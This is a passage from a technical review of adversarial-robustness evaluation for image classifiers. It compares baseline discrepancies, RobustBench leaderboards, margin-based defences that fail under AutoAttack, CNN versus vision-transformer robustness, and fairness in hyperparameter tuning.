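### Two baselines with the same name

Plain PGD adversarial training on ResNet-18 scores 44.33% in the benchmark and 48.51% in Pang and colleagues' experiments. The dataset, batch size, weight decay and optimizer are the same. These are the known differences, with the results below them:

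| | FastAT Benchmark | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 | 110 |
| Learning rate | one smooth cycle | 0.1, cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 105 |
| Checkpoint | best PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images | best PGD-10 accuracy |
| Label smoothing | 0.4, according to the general description | none |
| Attack steps in training | not stated | 10 |
| Batch norm mode during the attack | not stated | train |
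| Number of runs | 3 | 1 |
| Natural accuracy | 85.35% | 82.52% |
| PGD-10 | 48.35% | 53.58% |
| AutoAttack | 44.33% | 48.51% |

The choice of checkpoint and the batch normalization mode probably explain little of the gap, since each changed a ResNet-18's robust accuracy by less than 0.3 points in earlier studies. The smooth schedule is a more likely cause. The benchmark's network has higher natural accuracy and lower robust accuracy, a pattern expected from either robust overfitting or a weaker training attack. Changing one setting at a time could distinguish these explanations.

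The four-point gap is larger than most differences between competing defences. A new method that scored 47% would beat one baseline and fall short of the other, although both papers describe the baseline as PGD adversarial training on ResNet-18.

### Leaderboards of whole networks

RobustBench takes the opposite approach to the *FastAT Benchmark*. It tests finished networks with AutoAttack at a fixed perturbation limit and lets their creators choose the architecture, training data, schedule and amount of computation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that RobustBench covers 186 adversarially trained networks, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. RobustBench records each network's architecture and whether it was trained on extra data, but this information is not enough to separate the effect of the defence from the effects of other factors.

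Pan and Yao see this as a crisis of comparability. The criticism is fair if readers treat the leaderboard as a ranking of training methods. In the version that Pang and colleagues used, the best network trained at 8/255 without extra data was a WRN-34-20 with 53.74%. When Pang and colleagues raised the weight decay of a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, a method from 2019, it averaged 53.94% and moved to the top without any new idea about defence.

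A ranking of whole networks is still useful to someone choosing one to deploy, who needs to know how robust the network is but not whether its robustness came from the loss function or from more training images. Fixing the architecture and data would also have excluded the larger networks and generated images that have raised CIFAR-10 robustness most. Pan and Yao themselves credit RobustBench with making results much easier to reproduce and compare.

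They object more specifically to entries that use generated images. They cite *Rethinking RobustBench*, a 2025 paper they wrote with two colleagues, as evidence that training on huge synthetic datasets can make robustness estimates too optimistic. The concern is that some generated images may closely resemble test images, giving the network an unfair advantage.

Similarity between generated images and test images would not settle this on its own. The diffusion model behind the best-known set of generated images was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so it could not copy test images directly. A sample of 50 million realistic images will also contain closer matches to a given test image than a sample of 50,000, which is one legitimate reason more data helps. Testing the networks on newly collected photographs would give better evidence, because the advantage from generated images should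 shrink there if they mainly help with the original test set.

### The missing ordinary network

Most robustness papers don't compare a defended network's natural accuracy with that of a similar undefended network. Bunzel made this comparison for the networks on RobustBench. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 have an average natural accuracy of 87.49%, which is 12.01 points below the best undefended classifier. The average gap is 7.59 points when they are compared with undefended networks of the same or a related architecture.

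For 41 of the networks, Bunzel found a published figure for exactly the same architecture, and their average gap is 7.92 points. For the others, Bunzel used a substitute, such as an ordinary WRN-40-8 (95.34% natural accuracy) for WRN-70-16. The choice of substitute matters more on CIFAR-100, where the average gap is 17.47 points for all 38 networks and 13.96 for the ten with exact matches, although those ten may differ in other ways too.

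These comparisons match the architecture but not the training. The ordinary networks' figures mostly come from the original architecture papers and public code collections, whereas many of the robust networks were trained for much longer and on extra or generated images. An ordinary WRN-70-16 trained on the same images for the same number of epochs might score higher than the published figure. If so, the average gap understates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

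### A simple defence that beat a complex one, until AutoAttack

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) compares two defences that try to increase the margin, the distance from an image to the point where the prediction changes. The simple one, by Elsayed and others, estimates the margin as the gap between two class scores divided by the size of that gap's gradient. The complex one, DyART, searches for a point on the decision boundary and uses a more accurate formula for how the margin changes with the weights.

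The researchers trained a VGG-16, an older type of CNN, on CIFAR-10 with each method. They then added parts of DyART to the simple method one at a time. These are the versions with the highest accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy:

| Method | Natural accuracy | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Simple, after a period of ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
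| The same, with an exponential penalty and λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Under Auto-PGD alone, the improved simple method has almost 16 points higher robust accuracy than DyART, and its natural accuracy is also much higher. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy falls almost to zero, while DyART's is only 0.28 points lower than under Auto-PGD. The simple method rewards large gaps between scores, so its networks may produce scores so extreme that the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes. Croce and Hein found the same failure in an earlier defence.

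The researchers searched for good settings more thoroughly for the simple method than for DyART. For the simple method, they tried all 36 combinations of three learning rates, three batch sizes and four values of λ. DyART takes much longer to train, so they tried 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size with only three epochs of DyART each, then trained the ten best for 200 epochs. They took DyART's other settings, including λ, from the original paper, but left out the weight averaging and ten million generated images used there.

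None of this could explain a 33-point gap in DyART's favour. A more important problem was that the researchers selected settings by accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, so the search could favour networks that merely made this attack fail. More tuning with the same attack might have made the simple method look even better without making it more robust.

### CNNs and vision transformers

Comparing architectures poses the same difficulty, because a protocol that suits CNNs may not suit transformers. Teymourian and colleagues trained the vision transformer ViT-Small on CIFAR-10 with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule as their CNNs. With N-FGSM, it reached 21.52% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas ResNet-18 reaches 47.77% with the same method and a longer protocol in the *FastAT Benchmark*.

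Much of that gap exists because the transformer had not learned CIFAR-10 well, even without attacks. After ordinary training, its natural accuracy was only 72.95%, compared with the 93.02% that Bunzel lists for ResNet-18. Teymourian and colleagues point out that transformers usually need more data than CNNs, and they did not intend the experiment as a ranking of architectures.

On PathMNIST, the gap in robust accuracy between ViT-Small and the four CNNs disappeared with two-step PGD training. Under AutoAttack, ViT-Small scored 43.09% and the CNNs scored between 38.68% and 43.50%, but ViT-Small's natural accuracy was still at least eight points lower. With the study's own single-step method, SORA, ViT-Small trailed all four CNNs under attack as well.

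The size of the gap also depends on which optimizer the two networks share. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, a PreActResNet-18 led the larger transformer ViT-B by 14.8 points when both used SGD and by 27.5 points when both used AdamW.

Transformers catch up with CNNs when trained on enough images. After 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images, Wu, Song and colleagues' ViT-B/2 was slightly more robust than a WRN-70-16 with about three times as many weights (71.31% against 70.69%). Other parts of their training differed, so the 0.62-point lead is weak evidence that transformers are better, but the result is much stronger evidence that their large deficit in short runs on 50,000 images is not a fixed property of the architecture.

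### Shared settings or equal tuning

Giving every method the same settings removes one source of bias but can introduce another, because the settings have to come from somewhere. Pang and colleagues based theirs on Rice and colleagues' protocol for PGD adversarial training. They then checked whether a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ also suited other methods:

| Method, on WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack at 2 × 10⁻⁴ | AutoAttack at 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Gain (points) |
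|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% | 3.47 |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% | 2.89 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 44.24% | 45.66% | 1.42 |
| Single-step training | 42.99% | 44.06% | 1.07 |

All four methods improve, and their order is the same whichever of the two values they share. The gaps between them change because PGD adversarial training gains most. The best value could still differ between methods. TRADES also appears to have kept its usual λ of 6, well below the value that worked best for Wu and colleagues' WRN-34-10, so its lead might grow with tuning.

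The alternative is to tune every method separately. Teymourian and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of fast adversarial training. If a fast method needs many trial runs to avoid collapse, its users might as well use PGD, which is slower. They therefore used the same settings for SORA throughout, but allowed adjustments for competing methods. They say they spent at least as much time tuning many of those methods as tuning their own.

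The SORA paper's argument about compute is sound, but its comparison with N-FGSM involved some tuning. The paper sets two of SORA's three main parameters using PathMNIST, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were too easy to show a difference. PathMNIST is also where SORA has its most striking advantage over N-FGSM. The paper also searched for better N-FGSM settings, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

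On TissueMNIST, where they did no further tuning for any method, the result is different:

| Network | SORA, AutoAttack | N-FGSM, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 47.06% | 48.15% |
| ResNet-18 | 47.36% | 48.40% |
| WRN-28-10 | 45.92% | 47.76% |
| SENet-18 | 48.21% | 48.56% |

N-FGSM is more robust on all four networks, though by less than two points, and SORA has higher natural accuracy on each. SORA's main strength seems to be that it avoids disastrous results without needing new settings.

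Equal tuning also requires choosing whether to give each method the same number of trial runs or the same amount of computation. With the same number of runs, a method with more settings is searched less thoroughly. TRADES, for example, has a λ to tune, whereas PGD adversarial training in its usual form does not. With the same amount of computation, methods that need less computation per run get more runs. In the *FastAT Benchmark*, LIET could complete almost three runs in the time that averaged PGD takes for one.

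More attempts also mean more chances of a lucky result. If runs with identical settings have a standard deviation of 0.23 points, as in Gowal and colleagues' baseline, the best of ten will be about 0.35 points above the average. A paper that compared its best run of ten with a single baseline run would gain about a third of the usual TRADES advantage from luck alone. Repeating the chosen setting with new seeds removes this bias, because the new runs weren't used to choose the setting.
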